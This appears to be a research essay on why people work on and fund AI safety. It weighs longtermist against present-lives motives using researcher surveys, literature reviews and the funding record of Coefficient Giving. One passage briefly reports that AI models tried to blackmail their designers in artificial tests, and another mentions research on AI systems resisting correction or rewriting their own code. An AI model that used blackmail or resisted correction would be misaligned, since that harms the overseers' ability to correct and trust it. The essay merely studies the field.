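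**Future generations.** The reply closest to the critics' framing came from someone who did not work directly on existential risk. They said that if they did, they would be driven by the importance of preventing extinction or a permanently bad future. They argued that everything effective altruists did for other causes would otherwise be for nothing. Another forum user objected that people helped out of poverty would still have benefited.

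Another reply described a motive that fits neither side's account. This person worried about suffering on an astronomical scale and thought there was some chance of an afterlife, or of surviving indefinitely in a terrible state. They thought supporting organisations that try to prevent such suffering might lower their own odds of suffering this way, and called this "extreme longtermist self-interest". The motive combines tiny probabilities with enormous stakes, as critics say AI safety does, but it is meant to help the donor.

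**Danger to people now alive.** Some people in the field dislike the longtermist label because they expect the danger soon. In a discussion of cause priorities, one commenter wrote that many people working on AI safety saw AI as a near- or medium-term existential risk and did not want readers to think the danger was a century away. Another writer said that AI would plausibly affect "me, my loved ones, my community", and thought this was an important motivator for some people. The man who calculated his own chance of dying young made a similar point about himself. Self-reports like his show that the motive is real, but the claims about "many" and "some" people are the writers' impressions of their colleagues.

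**Harms already occurring.** This motive is hard to find in the evidence, partly because organisers recruit through LessWrong and courses on AGI, which mostly reach people interested in future systems. Bo and colleagues recruited more widely, and one doctoral student they interviewed connected the harms AI causes in society with researchers' moral conscience. The student's supervisor wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI, so the student was trying to "shoehorn in" topics they thought important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Pursuing these topics against a supervisor's wishes is quite good evidence of a motive.

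**Intellectual interest.** The forum user who put curiosity at 45% and the course participant who turned away for lack of interest both suggest that finding the problems interesting is part of the motivation. Interest can also explain which part of the field someone chooses. An engineer who enjoys taking programs apart may choose interpretability, even if fear first led her to read about AI safety.

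**Career and pay.** People in the field have argued publicly about how much career prospects explain the recent growth in applicants. A prominent critic of MATS claimed that half of its fellows could not explain, at the end of the programme, why AI might be an existential risk. A former participant in two cohorts thought this was somewhat true and recalled that fellows strongly worried about existential risk had been the exception. A MATS staff member said the claim was incorrect, but would have bet that the average fellow now spent much more time on machine-learning experiments than on reading. One person replied that machine-learning jobs at AI companies are among the best paid and most prestigious in the world, so a programme that leads to them will attract people who want those jobs.

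Nobody in that exchange had an actual count, and fellows who can't state the argument may still feel the worry. But if the former participant's memory is roughly right, many new safety researchers hold neither the critics' frame nor the present-lives case with much conviction. Critics would then be wrong to credit or blame them for holding a demanding moral philosophy.

MATS's alumni survey counted only the ways former fellows thought the programme had helped them. The most common answers were research or technical skill (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The accompanying commentary ranks connections and credentials above skill, which doesn't match the figures. Respondents noticed these benefits afterwards, and the benefits may not have been their reasons for joining, since someone can gain a better CV from a job they took for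 unselfish reasons.

According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the benefits of supervising fellows that mentors mentioned most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects.

**Friends and community.** One summer fellowship on existential risk received 631 applications from 556 people, who had most commonly heard about it through personal connections or effective altruist sources. How they heard about it doesn't show why they applied, but it is easier to take a strange-sounding danger seriously when a friend already does. Participants in the 2021 reading course often valued meeting others who took AI risk seriously. Some said it made the risk feel like a real concern, and one thought that being part of a community was probably the largest benefit of the course.

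### Why people's explanations of themselves mislead

People often reconstruct their motives later. A mathematician might have joined a safety team in 2019 because she liked the problems, then spent years among colleagues who talked about future generations. By 2026 she may sincerely remember joining to help those generations. Conversely, now that longtermism has so many critics, someone persuaded by Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may remember worrying mostly about his family.

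An interviewer can reduce this problem by asking about events, such as who first told the person about the job, before asking for reasons. For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025), interviewers asked computer-security researchers how they had chosen a particular project and what their long-term goals were. The answers revealed values such as caring and social justice, although some researchers never directly explained how their values had influenced their work.

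Documents written at the time are even better evidence of people's motives. If MATS kept its 2,200 statements and asked the same people for their reasons again in three years, it could compare the two accounts to see which motives had appeared or disappeared. Applicants would have to agree to this, and those who had left the field would be harder to reach.

The original statements are also flawed, because applicants write them to get in. MATS asks about motivation at the start of its application process. It advises applicants that wanting to work in AI is not enough, and that they should be "genuinely committed" to making it safe and already know the standard accounts of AI risk. Someone who mainly wants a well-paid job at an AI company therefore knows not to mention it. In 2026 a language model did the first screening, so applicants may also have written what they thought would pass it.

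The organisers of the 2021 reading course suspected that applicants might exaggerate their interest in an AI safety career. They therefore waited until the course was over, when nobody needed to impress the admissions team, to ask people how likely they were to pursue one now and how likely they had been before the course. But the "before" figure depended on memory, and people who had just enjoyed the course may have underestimated how interested they were when they signed up. It is therefore worth asking both when people apply and after the course ends.

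It also helps if the interviewer has no jobs or grants to give. In the 2025 interviews with AI company researchers, participants were anonymous by default, could skip questions and could review their quotations before publication. Those precautions would suit questions about motive too. The interviewers also explained the goals of their study at the start. That is good practice but would need some care here, because a researcher who hears that the study is testing whether AI safety is a longtermist movement may answer as a representative of the field. The interviewer could truthfully say that the study is about how people choose their careers.

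Another technique is to ask people about their colleagues. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) reports on 129 computing students in Canada and the United States who gave their own views about employers and estimated the views of others in their field. 48% had no concern about the military using their work, and a similar share thought the field agreed. People who are embarrassed to say that they chose a job for the money may be more willing to say so about others, so a large gap between the two answers could reveal something they are hiding, but it could equally be an honest mistake. The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey, for example, expected their community to be more longtermist than AE Studio found it to be, presumably not because they were hiding their own views.

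Most people also have several motives, so asking for their main reason works poorly. A researcher who is frightened by AI, fascinated by it and well paid has to pick one reason, and will probably pick whichever sounds best. Letting her select every reason that applies gives a fuller list, but doesn't distinguish minor reasons from major ones.

It is more useful to ask a safety researcher what she would do if one of her reasons disappeared. Jacobs (2026) did this with pay in *What is Work For?*, which surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A majority would leave their jobs if they were guaranteed an income equal to their current salary, but a fifth of workers would stay even if that income were 120% of their salary. A safety researcher who would stay on those terms has some motive other than money, which might be fear, curiosity or the company of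 her friends. The question about humanity dying out peacefully in a century would test whether she cares about the far future, and the question about harmless AI would test whether the problems themselves interest her.

Answers to such questions are still predictions, and people mispredict their own behavior, so past choices are firmer evidence. An interviewer can ask which offers someone turned down and what they gave up by doing so. If a researcher left an AI company for a charity that paid half as much, money is unlikely to have been her reason, but she could have moved out of concern for her children or for people in the year 3000, or to work on a better research problem.

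## Does the answer change when AI safety is defined more broadly?

The surveys of safety researchers drew respondents mostly from effective altruist forums, or from courses and fellowships about advanced AI. Engineers who test hiring software for racial bias or protect image-recognition systems against tampering would rarely have come across these surveys. Researchers disagree about whether "AI safety" includes such work.

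### Any harm, or mainly catastrophe?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini start from a definition they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. This includes research on biased hiring software and leaks of personal data as well as on systems that escape human control.

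Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would agree with this definition, and they find versions of it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and on Wikipedia. But they argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were only about catastrophic risks from future systems. Those researchers and organisations then treat work on bias, misinformation, privacy or the power of a few large companies as marginal, or as part of another field.

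Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to adopt the broad definition in earnest. They think it would encourage people to judge each project on its merits and give those who study social harms a say when politicians discuss AI safety. These are reasons to use the term broadly from now on, not evidence of what people who already call themselves AI safety researchers believe. The definition also concerns the aim of a project rather than the motives of the person doing it.

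Roytburg and Miller counted 20,690 conference authors, of whom 9,634 had published only safety work, 7,264 only ethics work and 3,792 a mixture. To illustrate how much the definition could matter, suppose that half of the safety authors, a fifth of the mixed authors and none of the ethics authors were longtermists (these shares are invented). Longtermists would then make up 50% of AI safety if it included only the safety authors, but 27% if it included everyone, with no change in anyone's views.

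The lower figure wouldn't refute the critics, though. Silva and Oduro, for example, contrast AI safety with AI ethics and object to the priorities of safety researchers. Adding ethics researchers to the total would show only that people outside the group they criticise don't share its philosophy. The 27% would be a good reply to someone who used "AI safety" for work on everything from deepfakes to human extinction and then claimed that longtermism motivated all of it.

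Another option is to let respondents decide whether their work counts as AI safety. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and required only that they saw their own research as relevant to AI safety and ethics. They wanted to include independent researchers, governance staff who may not publish, and people who feel that narrower definitions of AI safety exclude them. They also asked whether each person's main work was technical, sociotechnical, normative or about governance, because some disciplines don't fit neatly into either safety or ethics. A survey of motives could do the same and report each group separately, so readers could apply the definition they prefer.

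### What do safety papers cover?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to the growing habit of equating AI safety with preventing existential catastrophe. They think this habit may exclude people who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the existential danger against safety measures in general. To find out what the field covers, they reviewed its literature, most of it peer-reviewed.

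On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus. A paper matched if its title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as design, training, operation or deletion. The search found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by tracing work related to 11 influential papers.

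They screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts. They excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, papers whose motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI, and papers that applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 papers, about one in seven. They read these in full, added their own keywords to the existing ones, and sorted the papers by method and by the risk they addressed.

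Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh identified eight types of risk, listed here from most to least common, with an example of the work in each.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Detecting inputs that a model will probably misclassify |
| Lack of monitoring | Checking whether tools that explain a model's decisions are reliable |
| System misspecification | Making a trained model forget particular data |
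| Lack of control enforcement | Training language models on human feedback so that they follow instructions |
| Unsafe exploration | Measuring how safely a system behaves while it learns by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Defending a model against small changes to its input that are meant to fool it |
| Non-stationary distributions | Keeping a model accurate when new data differ from its training data |
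| Undesirable behaviour | Designing a system that lets people correct it |

The topics most clearly linked to fears of superintelligence, such as whether an AI system would accept correction or rewrite its own code, are among the least common. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which words tend to appear together in the papers. They found four clusters, one about trust, accountability and the effects of AI on people and society, and three about technical methods. They conclude that AI safety extends older traditions of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe, and that people in the field have a wide range of concerns and motivations.

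Their review is good evidence that a large body of academic work on safe AI has little to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence about the people critics have in mind, partly because of the search terms. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that still work on messy data, so a search for it will find many papers about noise and outliers. The people who wrote them may never have thought of themselves as working in AI safety, even if they mentioned safety as one reason for the research.

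Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge a more serious gap. They left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and they found preprints only when tracing related work, although much safety research first appears as preprints. Their search would also have missed much of what AI companies publish themselves. If longtermists in AI safety tend to write in those places, a review of journals and conference proceedings will make the field look less longtermist than it is.

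Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh treat the risks that papers address as a guide to researchers' motivations, but authors write papers partly to persuade reviewers. Someone who studies how language models work because she fears extinction may open her paper with the need to understand medical software, which few reviewers would question. The student who told Bo and colleagues about disguising a concern for society as ordinary AI research did something similar. An author may also mention catastrophe because other people's papers do. And many methods serve several purposes, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out. Protecting a model against attack, for example, is useful to people worried about either near-term or long-term risks.

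*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a follow-up by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, fills part of the gap. It adds 1,397 papers to the original 383, drawn from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Almost four-fifths of the enlarged collection came from sources that the first review had largely missed, although it still had no blog posts. The follow-up compares these 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers, the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences up to July 2025.

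In this comparison, ethics research has mostly dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety research has mostly focused on anticipating the risks of more capable systems. This finding is closer to the critics' picture than the first review's was, probably in large part because of the added papers. Still, the anticipated risks may be only a few years away.

### Are safety and ethics separate communities?

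Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords that they had chosen themselves. They then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. Papers that matched only one set of keywords counted as pure safety or pure ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, matched both sets.

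Roytburg and Miller report that among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two people in the same camp. If safety and ethics authors had chosen their co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 50%. Only 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the links between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a camp rose to 90.7%.

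The separation is real, but the 83.1% probably exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with other ethics authors. The three percentages fit together exactly if there are only two camps. For every 100 collaborations between the camps, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, would be within a camp.

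That sum doesn't separately count authors with a mixed record, who make up 2,328 of the 4,564, or 51%. Roytburg and Miller apparently either left them out or assigned each of them to a camp. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the 49% of authors at the two ends of the field.

The keywords record vocabulary, so they also don't show that half of these researchers belong to both communities. A researcher can use the word "fairness" without having much to do with the people who study it. Someone with nine papers on how to stop chatbots giving dangerous instructions would count as mixed after using one ethics keyword in a tenth.

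Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide partly to two complaints. Some people in ethics argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from harms that people already suffer. Some people in safety argue that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to act on. Only the complaint about distraction concerns longtermism, and a safety researcher could answer it with either the longtermist or the present-lives case. We can't tell from co-authorship data which answer safety researchers would give. People also tend to write papers with colleagues who work nearby, regardless of their views on the long-term future.

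Averages that treat safety and ethics researchers as one community can therefore mislead. If most safety researchers were longtermists and hardly any ethics researchers were, a single percentage for both would describe neither group. The collections of papers also don't show how big each group is, because their compilers chose where to look. Conferences on ethics and society supplied about 2.5% of the papers that Silva and Oduro studied, but half of those in the bridging paper.

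Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to work together on problems they share, such as the lack of transparency about AI systems, results that other researchers can't reproduce, and weak governance. They warn that crude stereotypes survive on both sides when people avoid discussing the differences. One example is the belief that people in AI safety are "uniformly committed to strong longtermism".

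They are surely right that this is a stereotype, given how divided even effective altruists are. But they use it to illustrate their argument, and it isn't a result of their study. They deliberately left out the two communities' beliefs because studying those beliefs would take sociological or anthropological research. The word "uniformly" also makes the stereotype easy to reject. Cremer and Kemp, for instance, explicitly allowed for differences among the people they criticised, and a field in which 70% of people were strong longtermists wouldn't be uniform either.

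### What worries AI researchers in general?

Under the broadest definition, anyone who builds AI and tries to make it less harmful does some safety work. This makes the concerns of AI researchers in general relevant, and surveys of them are much larger than surveys of safety specialists.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey they ran at University College London from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large online repository since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses. The 7.6% response rate they give counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% finished it. More than three-quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

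The one open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received 3,718 written answers. The team read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. The eight most common worries are listed below, followed by the two most relevant to AI safety in the narrow sense.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
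| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only about 3% put existential risk first. They present this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers, and as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

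Only about 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk, but no concern got a large share, because each person had to pick one and the answers covered dozens of them. Bias got 4.5%, only about one point more, but this doesn't mean AI researchers don't care about bias.

The total also depends on how the team categorized the answers. An answer about AI escaping human control might fall under "alignment and control" instead of "existential risk". The team also had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), general fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all five categories gives 12%, more than any single worry in the table. This is an upper limit, since one answer could appear in several categories and some of these people may not have been thinking of a catastrophe.

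In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the team's sorting, concedes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". She notes that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI, though she still considers such fears a small part of the whole.

A question that allows only one answer also doesn't show how strongly people feel or what they would have put second. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and is certain to flood the internet with fake videos. She might well write down the videos, because they are already here. Her answer would then look the same as that of a colleague who thinks extinction is impossible. If the team had let people rate each worry separately, it could have told the two apart.

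The survey doesn't show that the 126 were thinking about the far future either. O'Donovan and colleagues call existential risk long-term, but their category included any fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, whenever it might happen.

About half of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable. Around 5% of those who agreed worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. This fits the suggestion from the EA Survey that people's priorities depend both on what they expect AI to do and on how much they value future generations.

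O'Donovan and colleagues did not report separate results for safety specialists. Safety made up about 6% of papers at leading conferences in 2025, so the people who named existential risk could be mostly safety researchers or include hardly any.

### Why 3% and 78% can both be true

A survey by Severin Field seems to point the other way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 78% of AI experts agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", though its results table lists 77%. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses.

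The two results don't conflict. In the University College London survey, respondents who named existential risk had to leave out everything else. Field's respondents could agree with the statement even if they thought misinformation mattered far more. "Catastrophic" also covers disasters far less severe than the end of humanity.

Someone can agree with Field's statement without considering the danger serious. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Since 77% agreed with Field's statement, at least 20% must have agreed with both, assuming the same people answered both questions. They presumably think that researchers should pay attention to a danger that other people exaggerate, which is not the position that critics attribute to AI safety.

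Field gives separate results for safety researchers. On the five-point scale, their average agreement that technical researchers should be concerned was 4.71, compared with 3.95 for academics and 3.71 for people in industry. But the sample seems to have included only seven safety researchers, since Field put them at about 9% of the sample and all nine averages reported for them are multiples of one-seventh. If there were seven, an average of 4.71 means that at least six agreed. Most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

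The safety researchers also rejected the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, with an average of 1.86, while academics averaged 3.18. The safety researchers may expect AGI soon, or they may think it would be worth worrying about even if it were a century away, as a longtermist might. Two separate questions, one about when people expect AGI and one about whether a distant danger deserves attention now, would have distinguished these views.

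### Who wants more safety research?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked AI researchers whether they want more research on AI safety. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the group published the 2024 results in September 2026. In that round, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. This was little changed from the 2023 round, when DailyAI reported a figure of about 70%.

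AI Impacts collected the new answers in December 2024. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less there.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that in this series of surveys AI Impacts concentrates on existential risk and asks people for the probability of human extinction, which leaves little room for other ways of thinking about harm. The objection has some force for the questions about probability, but less for the question about research, which people could answer with any harm in mind.

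Many of those who wanted more safety research probably weren't thinking of extinction. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI might make false information easier to spread, while 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. If these percentages hold for the whole sample, at least 26% wanted more safety research without being especially concerned about misaligned AI, which is more than a third of everyone who wanted more.

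This is the best evidence in these surveys for a broad view of what safety research is for. But it comes from people who want more safety research done, most of whom work on other things. A computer-vision researcher may want someone to deal with deepfakes and never consider doing it herself. People who switch to safety research may be more worried about catastrophe than those who only support it.

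All this information dates from 2024, before AI agents broke into real companies' systems and before the heads of AI companies began calling for a slower pace. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. Most still saw the main dangers in how people might use the technology and in its effects on society, but 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much.

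## What motivates the funders of AI safety work?

Nobody seems to have published a survey or interview study that asks AI safety donors or grantmakers why they give. Such a study would be difficult to run because there are few funders and they give very unequal amounts, so the results could be almost useless if one large donor declined to answer.

The closest academic work is a book chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, which examines how this kind of philanthropy works and what makes it difficult. It describes the effort as unusually focused on technical problems and less on social ones. It also points out that funders get little feedback on their strategies because the harms may lie in the future, where nobody can study them. AI safety donors therefore have to rely on arguments more than donors who can count malaria cases.

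Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a 2024 meeting of leaders in effective altruism whose organisers chose attendees partly with funding decisions in mind. The results aren't evidence of funders' own priorities, because the published averages combine funders with other respondents and the questions about causes concerned how the whole movement should divide its resources.

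The remaining evidence is what funders publish about themselves and how they spend their money. A mission statement shows the reasons an organisation is willing to give in public, after its donors and press officers have influenced the wording. Grant and hiring criteria are better evidence because staff have to use them. Donors can explain their reasons in interviews, though they may be recalling decisions they made ten years ago. Grants show what a donor funded but not why, although the donor's other grants can offer a clue. For example, a large donation for mosquito nets would be hard to reconcile with a belief that nothing matters as much as the far future.

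### Who provides the money?

The most useful recent figures are in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 for people who want to apply for grants, donate or work in grantmaking. Many of its numbers are best guesses from public information, and it counts some money twice because certain funders give through others. Dividing each amount by the total gives these rough shares of philanthropic funding:

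| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1 billion | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| Others | about $30 million | 5% | about $50 million | 3% |

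Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gives more than all other funders of AI safety work combined. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reports a 2025 figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and training people for the field, which would make its share about 70%.

The estimates for 2026 are less reliable. The Longview figure is double the amount Longview added to its published total in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation had announced only $130 million in grants across all its causes when the bulletin came out.

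Funding on this scale is new. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019. Most of today's big funders were already involved when the sums were small, and according to the bulletin, AI's new prominence has not yet brought in much money from recent converts. This probably affects the mix of motives, because anyone who funded AI safety in 2015 had to act on speculative arguments about systems that didn't exist. Those early donors are likely to be more comfortable with long odds than people who start giving now.

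The table covers only philanthropy, which came to about $550 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. If governments spent $150 million in 2025, which is a guess, their share of the combined total was about a fifth. Government announcements can make it look as if states overtook private donors around 2023, when Britain promised £100 million for what became its AI Safety Institute, because adding up announcements counts several years of spending as one. Canada's C$50 million for its own institute, for example, covers five years.

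AI companies also employ many safety researchers. They don't publish comparable totals, so outsiders can't work out their share of the funding, but it may well be larger than governments' share.

### Why does Coefficient Giving fund AI safety?

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, though it also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, roughly a fifth of its giving that year. The couple's reasons therefore matter a great deal, as do those of the staff who choose the grants. Alexander Berger (2024), the chief executive, explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the staff recommend grants and do not ultimately control the couple's money, though the couple usually defer to them. In the early days, staff got approval by emailing Tuna. By 2026, a typical grant needed active approval from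 only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

In an interview with Ben Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger explained why Coefficient Giving first funded AI safety. He said the organisation had tried to be more philosophical than the Gates Foundation, which was part of what drew it to AI about ten years earlier, when other people found the subject weird. AI seemed worth attention then because it might "shape everything", which was "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

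This is the expected-value half of the critics' frame, and Berger, who heads the field's largest funder, states it openly. The other half is harder to find in his answer, because he didn't say whether an outcome would be "really big" because it killed eight billion people or because it prevented trillions from ever living. Others also had a large part in the decision he was describing. He had joined to research global health and was himself a bit sceptical about the work on AI.

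Coefficient Giving's criteria for choosing causes don't show whether concern for future people motivates its AI safety funding either. Berger wrote in 2024 that the organisation tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar, and looks for problems that affect many individuals, that other donors neglect and that money can help to solve. AI risk does well on the first criterion if future people count, but also if only people alive today count and the danger is large.

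One way to check whether Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending could be worthwhile for people alive today is to apply its standard for health grants. In 2024 it aimed to buy an extra year of healthy life for roughly every $50. By that standard, the $1 billion it expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 should do as much good as 20 million extra years of healthy life. Gregory Lewis assumed that extinction would take an average of 32.5 years of life from each person, which comes to 260 billion years for 8 billion people. The billion dollars would therefore meet the standard if it cut the chance of extinction by 77 in a million, or about one in 13,000. A grantmaker could easily believe that AI safety work achieves this, though nobody can measure it, and there is no sign that anyone at Coefficient Giving approved a grant because of this calculation.

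The rest of the budget is better evidence of the organisation's motives. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reports that, through 2022, about 70% of the money went to global health and wellbeing, a portfolio that includes farm animals, and 30% to the portfolio then called "Longtermism". The organisation expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026. The Next Web reports that roughly half of this is a one-off allocation to the health charities that GiveWell recommends.

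A risk-neutral strong longtermist would struggle to defend that division. It partly reflects a shortage of good projects, which Berger wrote in 2023 had been the main limit on longtermist spending. But a strong longtermist could have saved the money for later. Open Philanthropy instead divided its budget among "worldviews", broad sets of assumptions about what matters, so that the whole budget didn't go to the worldview with the most value at stake. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, also warned in 2022 against embracing the core ideas of effective altruism "without limits or reservations".

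So the organisation as a whole doesn't act like a strong longtermist. Some of the people who run its AI programme might still be strong longtermists, because an organisation that divides its budget among worldviews can employ people who would have given all of it to one.

The reasons Coefficient Giving now publishes are mostly about urgency. It wrote in 2025 that theoretical arguments had long convinced it AI could be catastrophic, and that evidence was now accumulating. Its examples included a model that had reached OpenAI's "High" risk level for biological and chemical misuse, and others that had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. In 2026 the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking gave two reasons for spending faster: AI might transform the world within the next few years, and safety organisations needed time to grow before a possible wave of new donations. One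 team now plans specifically for the possibility that transformative AI arrives that soon.

Urgency doesn't reveal whether longtermists are writing the cheques, since people with either outlook would hurry if they expected transformative AI soon.

Grantmakers also have careers to consider. During a 2023 hiring round, a recruiter said Open Philanthropy tried to set salaries so that pay was neither the main reason to work there nor the main reason to leave. Ajeya Cotra, who led its technical AI safety grants, said working there had been excellent for her career and had probably made her better known among AI companies and policymakers than a doctorate would have. She was answering a question about career development and didn't say this was why she took the job.

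### From "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks"

Open Philanthropy called this part of its work "global catastrophic risks" before it adopted the word "longtermism". Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grants on AI governance, pointed this out in 2023, citing posts from 2015 and 2018. In an early update under the original name, Open Philanthropy listed biosecurity as its highest priority and said it was also spending time on geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and AI.

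By mid-2021 Open Philanthropy's leaders were dividing their work by time horizon. When Karnofsky announced Berger's promotion to co-chief executive, he contrasted Berger's causes, which sought verifiable results "within our lifetimes", with his own, which were "directly aimed at affecting the very long-run future". At the same time, Open Philanthropy replaced the label "near-termist" with "Global Health and Wellbeing", partly because the new name described what the staff were trying to improve. It kept the longtermist label for Karnofsky's portfolio. For example, in a job advertisement for a longtermist movement-building team, it wrote that longtermism seemed to have more money available than good people to spend it on.

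Berger still referred to "our Longtermism portfolio" on 10 May 2023. By 18 October, when Cotra and five colleagues opened *AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session for job applicants, staff were calling it Global Catastrophic Risks.

When an applicant asked why the name had changed, Cotra answered that the staff didn't think people "need to take a long-termist philosophical stance" to work on risks from AI and biology. The staff had chosen the new name from a few candidates after some kind of survey. She added that it didn't reflect a sharp break with how they had been working, and she didn't think it implied any specific change of strategy.

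The job advertisements from that autumn support her account. Open Philanthropy wanted recruits to its AI governance team to be comfortable thinking in terms of expected value, and one senior role required a commitment to maximising expected impact per dollar. Applicants for several roles also had to be broadly sympathetic to the ideas in a list of essays. One was Karnofsky's series on why this could be the most important century in history, which draws heavily on what might happen in the very distant future. Another argued that AI systems could defeat humanity, which would give anyone hoping to be alive at the time a personal reason to worry. Muehlhauser told an applicant that his team welcomed disagreement, but that someone who rejected its overall approach would need to argue persuasively that another approach would do more to reduce existential risk.

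Open Philanthropy did change how it divided its money. In a review that began at the end of 2022, it concluded that global catastrophic risks should get more of each additional dollar, provided the opportunities were good enough. Berger explained that a fall in the stock market had shrunk the organisation's assets, so it needed to be choosier, and that this affected health grants more because their estimated cost-effectiveness varied less.

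Suppose every health project produces between 9 and 11 units of good per dollar, while AI projects produce from 1 to 100 (the numbers are invented). If the funder raises its minimum from 9 to 12, it will stop funding all the health projects but keep most of the AI projects it funded before.

The other reason was the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a major donor to work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected his Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. Without that money, the best projects on AI and pandemics were more likely to need a donor. Neither reason depends on a new view about future generations, although the estimates of what AI projects achieve may already have counted those generations.

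Open Philanthropy's staff probably always had both longtermist and other reasons for working on AI risk, in different proportions, and had come to think that the "longtermist" label misdescribed some of them. Karnofsky thought AI risk was worth working on even if it affected far fewer people than longtermists suppose, and the organisation was returning to a name it had used before the FTX scandal. A critic could still say that it kept its longtermism and hid the word, which the timing makes plausible. FTX had collapsed less than a year earlier, and its founder had come to stand for what Berger called a "reckless, maximizing strand" of effective altruism. Staff might well have wanted a label with fewer associations, even though Cotra gave a different reason.

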